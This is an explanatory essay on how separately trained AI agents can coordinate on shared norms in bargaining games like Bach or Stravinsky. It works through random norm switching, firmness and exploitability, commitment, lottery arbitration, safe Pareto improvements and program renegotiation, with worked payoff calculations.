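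However, the agents don't need to draw the same rule, only rules that lead to the same outcome. If both draw from the utilitarian, egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules in the concert game, they draw the same rule a quarter of the time. But the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both select the fair coin, so the agents' rules select the same outcome three-eighths of the time.

Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents with many norms should favour those their partner is likely to use. Suppose two agents each draw one of two norms every round until they match. If both draw the same favourite with 80% probability, they lose about half a round on average, compared with one round if they draw both norms with equal probability. If their favourites differ, they lose about 2.1 rounds, or 7.8% of the value.

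*Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* includes a small demand game in which two agents split a coin. Each asks for 0.4 or 0.6, bargaining costs each of them 0.1, and either can opt out. Wang and Sandholm consider having the agents choose randomly until they reach a Pareto-optimal agreement, but reject this because an agent with a preference won't choose randomly unless it expects that to be its best reply.

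Wang and Sandholm's alternative adapts Young's adaptive play so that each agent repeats its best reply for *k* rounds at a time. Once the last *k* rounds all show the same agreement, the agent keeps to it permanently. They prove that the agents are very likely to reach a nearly Pareto-optimal agreement in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The proof requires both agents to run this algorithm, so their owners must have agreed on the method, though not necessarily on the division.

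### When both agents switch at once

Random draws can break a cycle that traps two agents who always go where their partner went last time. If one starts at Bach and the other at Stravinsky, both switch after the first miss. They miss again, switch back and continue like this forever, although each is willing to go to either concert.

An agent can avoid this by switching only some of the time. If it switches with probability *s* after a miss, it meets a fixed partner in the next round with probability *s*. Two agents that both use this rule meet with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), since exactly one of them has to switch. The table shows how many rounds they lose on average if they miss each other in the first round.

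| Chance of switching after a miss | Rounds lost with a fixed partner | Rounds lost with a partner using the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 1 | They never meet |

An agent that draws uniformly from two norms switches half the time, which is the best choice against a partner using the same rule. Against a partner that never switches, switching at once is better. An agent that meets a stranger can't tell from the first failure to coordinate which kind of partner it faces.

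A tie-breaking rule removes this problem by deciding in advance who switches. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) gives an example for agents that can identify themselves, in which the agent with the lowest name performs the lowest-ordered action. For norms, the rule might have player 2 adopt player 1's norm after a miss. If one move reveals the norm, the agents lose at most one round, however many norms they accept. With ten norms, the average loss falls from 26% to 3.6%.

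Both owners must have the same rule, though. If each owner expects its own agent to switch, both agents will, and if each expects the other's agent to switch, neither will. The rule also favors player 1, who always gets its preferred norm. A public random signal that picks who switches would treat the players equally, but the owners would have to agree to use it.

Stastny and colleagues call this kind of agreement a higher-order norm, which is a norm whose complying policies are themselves norm-adaptive. Examples are "draw again after every miss" and "player 2 gives way". Owners can disagree about higher-order norms just as they can about welfare functions. Random switching tolerates this disagreement better than a fixed rule does, because two agents that switch with different probabilities will still eventually arrive at the same norm.

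### Other ways to find a common norm

Agents that can talk before they act may not have to search for an outcome they all accept. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, each agent announces an offer group, the set of joint outcomes it would accept. The deal consists of the outcomes that appear in every offer group. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one, and all the agents must carry it out. The announcements reveal the overlap without using up a round of play. Stastny and colleagues compare amTFT(W) to this approach because amTFT(W) implicitly searches for an overlap between the agents' sets.

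An agent that expects its partner to accept either concert does best by offering only its own favourite. If both agents reason this way, their offers don't overlap. To fix this, Rosenschein and Genesereth propose a composite offer, which combines both concerts into a single package that the other agent must match exactly. In their symmetric version of the game, this gives each agent an average payoff of 1.5.

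Their solution also assumes that the agents are "similar bargainers", meaning that both accept any outcome that gives them at least some common threshold. In the asymmetric concert game, the original disagreement returns as a disagreement over that threshold. If it is 2, player 1 accepts both concerts but player 2 accepts only Stravinsky, so they get 2 each. If it is 1, both accept both concerts, and the arbiter's random choice gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Player 1's owner would prefer the lower threshold and player 2's owner the higher one. The agents therefore need a common threshold and a common scale for comparing their payoffs, in addition to a channel, an arbiter and a way to make promises binding.

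A designer can also make the search part of the agent's planning. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) describes agents that know which coordination mechanism they are using and treat its current state as part of the state of the world. They can then calculate how likely coordination is, how much a failure would reduce later payoffs, and whether to enter the situation at all. In the concert game, player 2 can expect 1.44 per round from searching between two norms. If some other activity yielded 1.6, a player 2 that planned this way would skip the concerts, even though meeting at Stravinsky would yield 2. This planning assumes that the agents already share the mechanism. Stastny and colleagues add that Boutilier designed the approach for pure coordination games, in which nobody has a reason to object to the mechanism's choice.

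#### Inferring the norm from behaviour

amTFT(W) draws again after a mismatch without giving more weight to the norms that best fit its partner's past behaviour. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use that evidence. Their agents live in a simulated world with apple trees, a river that needs cleaning and marked territories. Possible norms include a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory and a duty to pay the agent that cleans the river.

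Each agent starts with a probability for every possible norm and updates it by Bayes' rule. A norm becomes more probable when other agents act as it requires, especially against their own interests. The agent then either complies with every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold, or samples a set of norms according to their probabilities and follows it for a while. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that this takes orders of magnitude less experience than learning norms by trial and error from punishment. Newcomers quickly learned the norms of an existing group, and groups whose members began with different beliefs could converge on a common set of norms.

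The agents learn quickly because they assume that everyone follows one shared set of norms and already knows what it is. This is roughly true for a newcomer among experienced agents, but false when two separately trained agents first meet. For example, suppose agent 1 gives the Bach norm a probability of 60%, agent 2 gives the Stravinsky norm 60%, and both assume that a partner follows the shared norm 90% of the time. Each goes to the concert it considers more likely to be the norm, so they end up at different concerts.

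Agent 1 has seen its partner go to Stravinsky, so its probability for Bach drops to 14%. Agent 2's probability for Stravinsky drops to 14% for the same reason. Both switch and miss again, which returns both probabilities to 60% and restarts the cycle. Careful inference therefore leaves the agents missing each other forever, just as simple copying did. Sampling a norm according to its probability would break the cycle, because the agents would eventually meet and each meeting would strengthen the same norm for both. The choice between a threshold and sampling could therefore determine whether two strangers ever agree, even though it looks like a technical detail in a large group.

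A central authority could avoid the problem by choosing one norm for everyone. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, train such an authority to set the rules by which a population judges its members' reputations. The authority sees only a sample of interactions, and a smaller sample makes it harder to infer people's strategies. A marketplace might set the norm for the agents that trade on it. Two companies that negotiate directly have no such authority unless they agree on one.

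#### Inferring the strategy and replying to it

Language models can make similar inferences without a separate learning program. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes an agent that reads the history of play and guesses which strategy from a fixed menu its partner is using. It then simulates several of its own strategies against that one and uses the best. The agent samples its guess according to each strategy's probability instead of always choosing the most likely one, so its play has some of the randomness that two adaptive agents need.

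An agent that acts on one sampled guess while it is still unsure can lose payoff. Kang shows that the expected loss, as a share of the largest possible payoff, is at most 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible strategies. That limit is 50% when two strategies are equally likely and 18% when one of the two has a probability of 90%. Under further conditions, the agents' play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem doesn't establish how many rounds this takes or which equilibrium they reach.

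The most important condition is that the partner's true strategy is on the menu. This allows for partners that learn, because a single strategy can include rules for changing one's behaviour. But somebody has to write that strategy down. A menu containing only "always Bach" and "always Stravinsky" doesn't describe an agent that redraws its norm after every miss. Owners who build their agents separately would therefore have to anticipate each other's designs.

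Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, with 20 runs per game. In one of them, a version of Bach or Stravinsky, the copies always went to the same place in rounds 190 to 200. They also did so when they instead just chose an action, or predicted the partner's next move and replied to it. This shows that copies of one model can settle on an agreement, but not how long they take. For owners with a discount factor of 0.96, the rounds from 190 onwards hold only about 0.04% of the total value, so a pair could score 100% in the measured rounds after losing almost all of that value in earlier ones.

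When the goal was to take turns between the two places, Kang described this pattern in the prompt and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. Agents that inferred a strategy and simulated replies took turns correctly in every late round, while agents using the two simpler methods never did. The first group's rate fell to 78.6% when the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards. The simpler agents therefore needed a way to plan ahead as well as a shared description of the norm.

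The prompt specified turn-taking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have found it by themselves. Both copies also had the same menu of strategies. A closer test of separately built agents would give each one a different menu and a different expected norm, and count the rounds they lose before they first agree.

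## Choosing which norms to accept without being exploited

An agent that will follow any reasonable norm rarely fails to reach a deal, but its partner can take advantage of that. In the asymmetric concert game, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1 if they meet at Bach, each gets 2 if they meet at Stravinsky, and neither gets anything if they go to different concerts. If player 1 goes wherever player 2 insists on going, player 2 does best by insisting on Stravinsky, and player 1 gets 2 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness.

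Player 2 can do this without breaking any rule. Always going to Stravinsky serves an impartial welfare function, so player 1 can't tell whether player 2's owner cares about equality or chose the norm because it benefits player 2. Player 1's owner could guard against this by rejecting the egalitarian norm. But if player 2's owner rejects the utilitarian norm for the same reason, the agents never go to the same concert.

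### Firmness as a claim

Owners can also choose something in between. Suppose both agents accept both norms, but after a mismatch each picks again and chooses its own favourite with probability *a*. As with random switching, they match with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) in each round, which is 50% if *a* is 0.5 and 18% if *a* is 0.9.

The even draw is best for the pair, but neither owner has a reason to keep to it. If player 1 draws Bach with probability *a* and player 2 draws Stravinsky with probability *b*, they meet at Bach with probability *a*(1 − *b*) and at Stravinsky with probability (1 − *a*)*b*. When *b* is ½, these probabilities add up to ½ whatever *a* is, so player 1 can draw Bach more often without delaying agreement. A share *a* of the agreements will then be at Bach.

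The table shows the average payoff per round for three levels of firmness, with a discount factor of 0.96. If *m* is the chance of a match in each round, player 1's payoff is [4*a*(1 − *b*) + 2(1 − *a*)*b*] / (0.04 + 0.96*m*), and player 2's is calculated the same way.

| Player 1 draws Bach | Player 2 draws Stravinsky 50% of the time | 90% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 2.88, 1.44 | 2.12, 1.83 | 1.92, 1.92 |
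| 90% | 3.65, 1.06 | 2.54, 1.27 | 1.47, 1.47 |
| Always | 3.85, 0.96 | 2.94, 0.74 | 0, 0 |

If 50% and 90% were the only options, each owner would do better with 90% whatever the other chose, but both would end up worse off than if both had chosen 50%. Once an agent can insist every time, choosing how firm to be becomes another demand game, because a firmer agent gets more from a flexible partner but two agents that never give way get nothing.

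Each agent does best to insist every time unless its partner insists more than about 96% of the time, in which case it does best to give way immediately. There is also an equilibrium in which both insist 96% of the time. They lose about a third of the value while they wait, and each ends up with roughly what it would have got by giving way immediately.

An owner usually has to choose a strategy without knowing how firm the partner will be. If every partner either always insists or chooses at random with even odds, always insisting does better as long as fewer than a third of partners do the same. If owners kept switching to the better strategy until exactly a third of agents always insisted, one pair in nine (11%) would never meet. That is far below the 56% of pairs that fail to meet in a single round under the mixed equilibrium.

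### What the equilibrium bound establishes

Stastny and colleagues support the tradeoff with an argument in an appendix. Player 1 follows a norm *w* and player 2 follows a different norm *w*′. Let πʷ be the equilibrium in which both follow *w*, and πʷ′ the one in which both follow *w*′. Cross-play combines player 1's policy from πʷ with player 2's policy from πʷ′. The appendix states that each player *i* gets no more from this than the smaller of its values under the two norms:

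*V*ᵢ(cross-play) ≤ min{*V*ᵢ(πʷ), *V*ᵢ(πʷ′)}

The stated reason is that a player who got more would want to switch policies, so one of the two profiles could not be an equilibrium.

That reasoning supports only part of the bound. In πʷ′, player 2 already uses its cross-play policy. If player 1 switched to its policy from πʷ, the result would be exactly the cross-play outcome, and in equilibrium this switch can't benefit player 1. The same argument applies to player 2 in πʷ. So what follows is

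*V*₁(cross-play) ≤ *V*₁(πʷ′) and *V*₂(cross-play) ≤ *V*₂(πʷ).

A player's payoff in cross-play is at most its value under its partner's norm. It can exceed the player's value under its own norm, because moving from πʷ to cross-play changes the partner's policy, which can make the player better off.

The two bounds agree when each player follows the norm it prefers, because its value is then lower under the partner's norm. In the concert game, both bounds give limits of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The bounds differ when each player follows the norm that favours the other. The argument then gives limits of 4 and 2, while the stated bound still gives 2 and 1.

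A small change to the game shows that the stated bound can fail. Suppose the players get (2.5, 1.2) instead of nothing when player 1 goes to Stravinsky and player 2 goes to Bach. Meeting at either concert is still an equilibrium, Bach still has the highest total payoff, and Stravinsky is still best for the worse-off player. A lottery that picks Bach a quarter of the time and Stravinsky otherwise would give (2.5, 1.75), so the new outcome is Pareto-dominated, as the appendix requires. Yet both players get more than the stated bound allows.

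The tradeoff therefore still applies to agents that hold out for their own favourite norms. It doesn't apply when each agent defers to the other, because no outcome in the concert game has payoffs as high as (4, 2), so those limits don't exclude any outcome.

#### How long to hold out

An owner can use the surviving bound to decide when an agent should give way. Suppose player 1 wants Bach to remain an equilibrium. Player 2 gets 1 per round by accepting Bach, so it must not get more than that by holding out for Stravinsky. Since Stravinsky gives player 2 twice as much, player 1 must let half the total discounted value be lost before conceding. With a discount factor of 0.96, player 1 should go to Bach for 17 rounds and then to Stravinsky permanently, because 2 × 0.96¹⁷ is just under 1.

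Against a partner that can't change, this policy earns player 1 about 1 per round. Player 1 would earn 0 by never yielding and 1.92 by drawing evenly from the start. Two agents that both hold out for 17 rounds waste half the value before either moves, and then need a random draw to avoid swapping concerts.

The necessary delay depends on how much the partner stands to gain. If player 2's payoff were only 4% higher under Stravinsky than under Bach, losing a single round would make holding out unprofitable. An agent can therefore concede quickly when the difference between norms is small, and resist longer only when it is large.

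#### What unforgiving punishment can do

Proposition 1, also in the appendix, describes how badly cross-play can go in repeated games. It assumes that each norm has an optimal policy without randomness, and that each player gets more under its preferred norm than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff its partner can hold it to when the player responds as well as possible.

In the proof, each agent follows its norm until its partner departs from that norm once, and then holds the partner to its minimax payoff forever. These policies are still optimal when both agents share a norm, because neither ever departs from it. If their norms differ, each agent eventually sees the other depart, and both punish for the rest of the game, during which neither gets more than its minimax payoff.

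In the concert game, the minimax payoffs are 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 punishes by going to Bach and player 2 by going to Stravinsky, so when both punish, each gets 0. The proposition shows only that such policies exist. An owner can avoid this result by choosing a punishment that ends, or by having the agent check for another norm before punishing, as amTFT(W) does.

### Commitment and the temptation to be stubborn

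Long before anyone trained agents to negotiate, Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that bargaining power often comes from "the power to bind oneself". In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for it. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

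The bet works only if the seller can see it and hasn't already made a similar one. Schelling also imagines bargainers who exchange letters that become binding when signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which commits them to incompatible positions.

Owners who train their agents separately each fix their agent's firmness before learning the other's. A firm policy kept secret risks a failed deal, and it can't deter the other side from making a high demand. An owner could publish its agent's policy early, in a form that others can check, but that encourages a race to publish first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar danger in its research agenda, where two AIs each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

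Bargainers are still tempted to commit when they aren't sure the commitment will hold. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen showed that clashing attempts to commit may be unavoidable if bargainers can commit only before they negotiate and can't be certain of success. In a simplified version of the model, each side's attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one side is committed, it takes the whole surplus of 1. If neither is, they split it evenly, and if both are, they get nothing.

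An attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*. Against a partner that tries to commit, an agent earns (1 − *q*²)/2 on average if it also tries and (1 − *q*)/2 if it doesn't. Against a partner that doesn't try, it earns (1 + *q*)/2 on average if it tries and ½ if it doesn't. Both agents therefore try, as long as trying itself reduces their payoff only slightly, and they clash with probability *q*², which is 25% when *q* is 0.5 and 81% when *q* is 0.9.

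Anbarci and colleagues group this model with one that Crawford published in 1982. In Crawford's model, bargainers learn how much they will lose by backing down only after they have made their demands. The owner of a trained agent may have a similar problem, since self-play seldom shows how a policy behaves after a long series of failures.

*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers who start with incompatible offers and agree once one side's commitment to its offer lapses, which happens at random. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. An agent that gives way with a small probability each round behaves in much the same way, and a partner whose own commitment is likely to last longer does best to wait.

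#### What a reputation for yielding does

Flexible agents can also cause disagreement by encouraging their partners to ask for more. *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining* (Kambe, 2013) studies players who might be a "chicken type". This type accepts the other side's demand as soon as the two demands clash, unless the offer is below some minimum. If nobody yields, the players give up some of their payoff to enter formal bargaining, where the more modest demand determines the division.

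Suppose player 1 makes the first demand and has a 20% chance of being a chicken type that accepts anything. If formal bargaining costs each player less than about 11% of the prize, player 1 claims 56% and player 2 claims all of it, so their demands clash. Demands also clash when the players make them at the same time. In both cases, the player facing a possible chicken type benefits. If only the player who demands second might be a chicken type, a modest chance of this changes nothing, because the first player fears that an ordinary opponent would respond with a slightly lower demand and win.

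In Kambe's model, the partner never claims more than the chicken type would accept, so a norm-adaptive agent can limit what others take from it by leaving the least favourable norms off its list. Kambe also notes that in the original demand game, where incompatible demands leave both players with nothing, a chicken type may make no difference unless it is quite likely. The threat of getting nothing keeps demands down, so a remedy that weakens this threat may let demands rise.

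### Settling a clash by lottery

Anbarci and Boyd proposed a demand game with a second stage. If the two players' claims are incompatible, a lottery chooses between them with probability *p*, and both players get nothing with probability 1 − *p*. Whether this helps depends on the value of *p*.

Suppose the players divide a prize of 1, and player 2 claims 1 − *x*. Player 1 can claim *x* and be sure of getting it, or claim everything. If player 1 claims everything, the lottery takes place with probability *p* and gives player 1 either 1 or *x* with equal probability, so player 1 expects *p*(1 + *x*)/2. Claiming *x* is at least as good only if *x* is at least *p*/(2 − *p*), and the same minimum applies to player 2's share.

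If *p* is ½, each player must get at least a third. Divisions of 60–40 and 40–60 are still equilibria, so separately trained agents can still clash over them, though half of the clashes now end in a settlement. If *p* is ⅔, only the even split remains, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome here. If *p* is any higher, no agreement is stable and both players claim everything. Anbarci and colleagues report the same pattern for the general game and cite a 2012 experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich that confirmed the last part.

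Extreme claims are less of a problem in the concert game because it has only two possible agreements. If both agents insist on their favourites, the lottery gives them 3*p* and 1.5*p* on average. An agent that gives way to an insistent partner gets 2 or 1, so both should insist if *p* is above ⅔. When *p* is 0.9, they get 2.7 and 1.35, which is close to what the Nash rule's fair coin gives them and more than they get by searching at 90% firmness. A short list of acceptable norms can therefore protect the lottery from excessive claims. The owners still have to agree on that list and on *p*, and they need someone with the authority to enforce the result.

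Anbarci and colleagues study a version of the Nash demand game in which arbitration becomes less likely the further apart the claims are, and the arbiter may favour one side. As arbitration becomes rare, the outcome approaches a division weighted by each player's chance of being favoured. This result requires both players to hold the same belief about that chance. If each owner is instead 60% sure that the arbiter favours its own agent, each may train its agent to expect about 60% of a fixed prize.

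### Making failure cheaper without choosing a division

The lottery requires owners to agree on how to settle a clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a new set of instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as under the old ones, even if nobody can say how the original game would have turned out.

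In their example, two countries claim the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. If both send armies to demand it, they fight and get −3 each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 1 each. The governments could instead tell their commissions to make demands without armies, but to treat a clash as still worth −3. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands, but a clash now leaves the countries with 1 each.

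This guarantee assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each government must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Otherwise, a country that sent an army could take advantage of one that didn't. The commissions still disagree as often as before, but their disagreements do less harm to their countries.

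The concert game doesn't allow this kind of improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies players who first play a symbolic copy of the game and commit to real actions that depend on its result. Preserving the strategic structure requires each player's new payoff to be a linear function of the old one, *mv* + *b*, with *m* above 0. But neither concert can become better for one player without becoming worse for the other, so the payoffs for both concerts must stay the same. For player 1, these are 4 and 2, and the only linear function that keeps both leaves every payoff unchanged, including the 0 for a mismatch.

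#### Payments and outside buyers

Payments between the players can make an improvement possible. The concert game meets the conditions that Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove for this, because the outcome with the highest total, Bach, is also player 1's best. Player 1's payoff can change from *v* to 2 + *v*/2, while player 2's stays the same. If the symbolic game ends at Stravinsky, both go to Bach and player 1 pays player 2 one unit, so they get 3 and 2. If it ends in a mismatch, they get 2 and 0.

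Player 2 gains nothing from this scheme. The players must also waste 3 of the 5 available units after a mismatch, because keeping them would change the incentives in the symbolic game. And the scheme only works if the payoffs are transferable, as money is.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's other method, the players sell an outsider the value they would otherwise waste. They commit to going to Bach whatever the outcome of the symbolic game, and use payments to give each other the amounts that game assigns. The buyer gets the remainder, which is 5 after a mismatch, 1 after Stravinsky and nothing after Bach. If the buyer expects the mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 3. If the buyer pays that price and the players split it equally, their average payoffs rise from 1.33 and 0.67 to 2.83 and 2.17, which add up to the full 5.

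The sale must not affect how the agents play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore require that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer has no influence over them and that they learn nothing from the price. The owners must also choose one of many schemes. In randomly generated games, safe improvements were more common when payments were allowed, but choosing a scheme tended to be a harder bargaining problem.

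### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study owners who submit programs that can read each other's code. This ability alone doesn't prevent bargaining failure. In one of their examples, two assistants schedule a meeting, and each owner prefers a different slot. If each owner expects the other's program to demand its favourite slot but yield to any program that always insists, each does best to submit a program that always insists, and the assistants don't agree on a slot.

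DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program has a default, and the programs first compute the outcome their defaults would produce together. If that outcome is inefficient, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players as the default outcome. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the defaults apply. In the scheduling example, the programs could move from a clash to a third slot that neither owner likes best but both prefer to no meeting.

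The central theorem is that, under its assumptions, owners lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate to outcomes that bring each player up to the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. If both owners do this, each player gets at least that payoff. In the concert game, the efficient outcomes run from (4, 1) to (2, 2), so player 1 is guaranteed at least 2 and player 2 at least 1. The equilibrium argument sets the same limits when each agent holds out for its own norm. Stastny and colleagues had suggested that agents with some way to coordinate might reach those limits, and renegotiation is one way to do so.

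DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players can end up barely above the guarantee, even if they renegotiate many times and improve the outcome each time. Each may expect the other to concede almost everything in the last round, and so offer very little before then. In the concert game, they could end up with payoffs near 2 and 1, although a fair coin flip would give them 3 and 1.5 on average.

The assumptions are also demanding. Owners must submit their programs at the same time, know all the payoffs and be able to verify how the other program works. They must be certain that a partner won't treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate, and they must choose to renegotiate even when they expect to do equally well without it. They also need a common rule for picking from the overlap, though DiGiovanni and colleagues show this is a pure coordination problem.

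### When a fallback raises demands

A safe fallback makes a given pair of policies better off, but owners who know about it may train different policies. Suppose every mismatch in the concert game leads to (2, 1). Against an insistent partner, an agent then gets the same payoff whether it insists or gives way, and against a flexible partner it does better by insisting. Owners who expect the fallback therefore have no reason to train flexible agents. If both agents always insist, they get 2 and 1, about 31% less than the 2.88 and 1.44 that two agents who draw evenly earn without a fallback.

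The symbolic game with payments avoids this problem because rescaling a player's payoffs leaves its preferences between options unchanged. But the improvement is much smaller, since player 2 still gets nothing after a mismatch. A fallback with higher payoffs tends to weaken the incentive to avoid a clash.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this an open problem and writes in its agenda that the renegotiation algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which "invites exploitation". A program could instead offer the fallback only to partners that would have made the same demands without it. The program would then have to verify what a partner would have demanded if there were no fallback, which is difficult even with access to the partner's code and harder if the partner's policy is a large neural network.

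The agenda proposes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the fallback. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would have if it had known in advance that the partner would not take part. An agent that always demands 60% meets the first. It fails the second if its owner chose 60% because a fallback seemed likely, and would otherwise have chosen 50%. Such an agent is especially dangerous to partners without a fallback, because its higher demand can still leave them with nothing.

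An owner could meet the second condition for a trained agent by finishing training in an environment where both agents get nothing if their demands clash, fixing the policy, and only then adding the fallback. The agent's demands couldn't reflect the fallback because the agent never encountered it during training. The other owner would still need evidence that training happened in that order, and that nobody chose the agent's norms or firmness with the fallback in mind.
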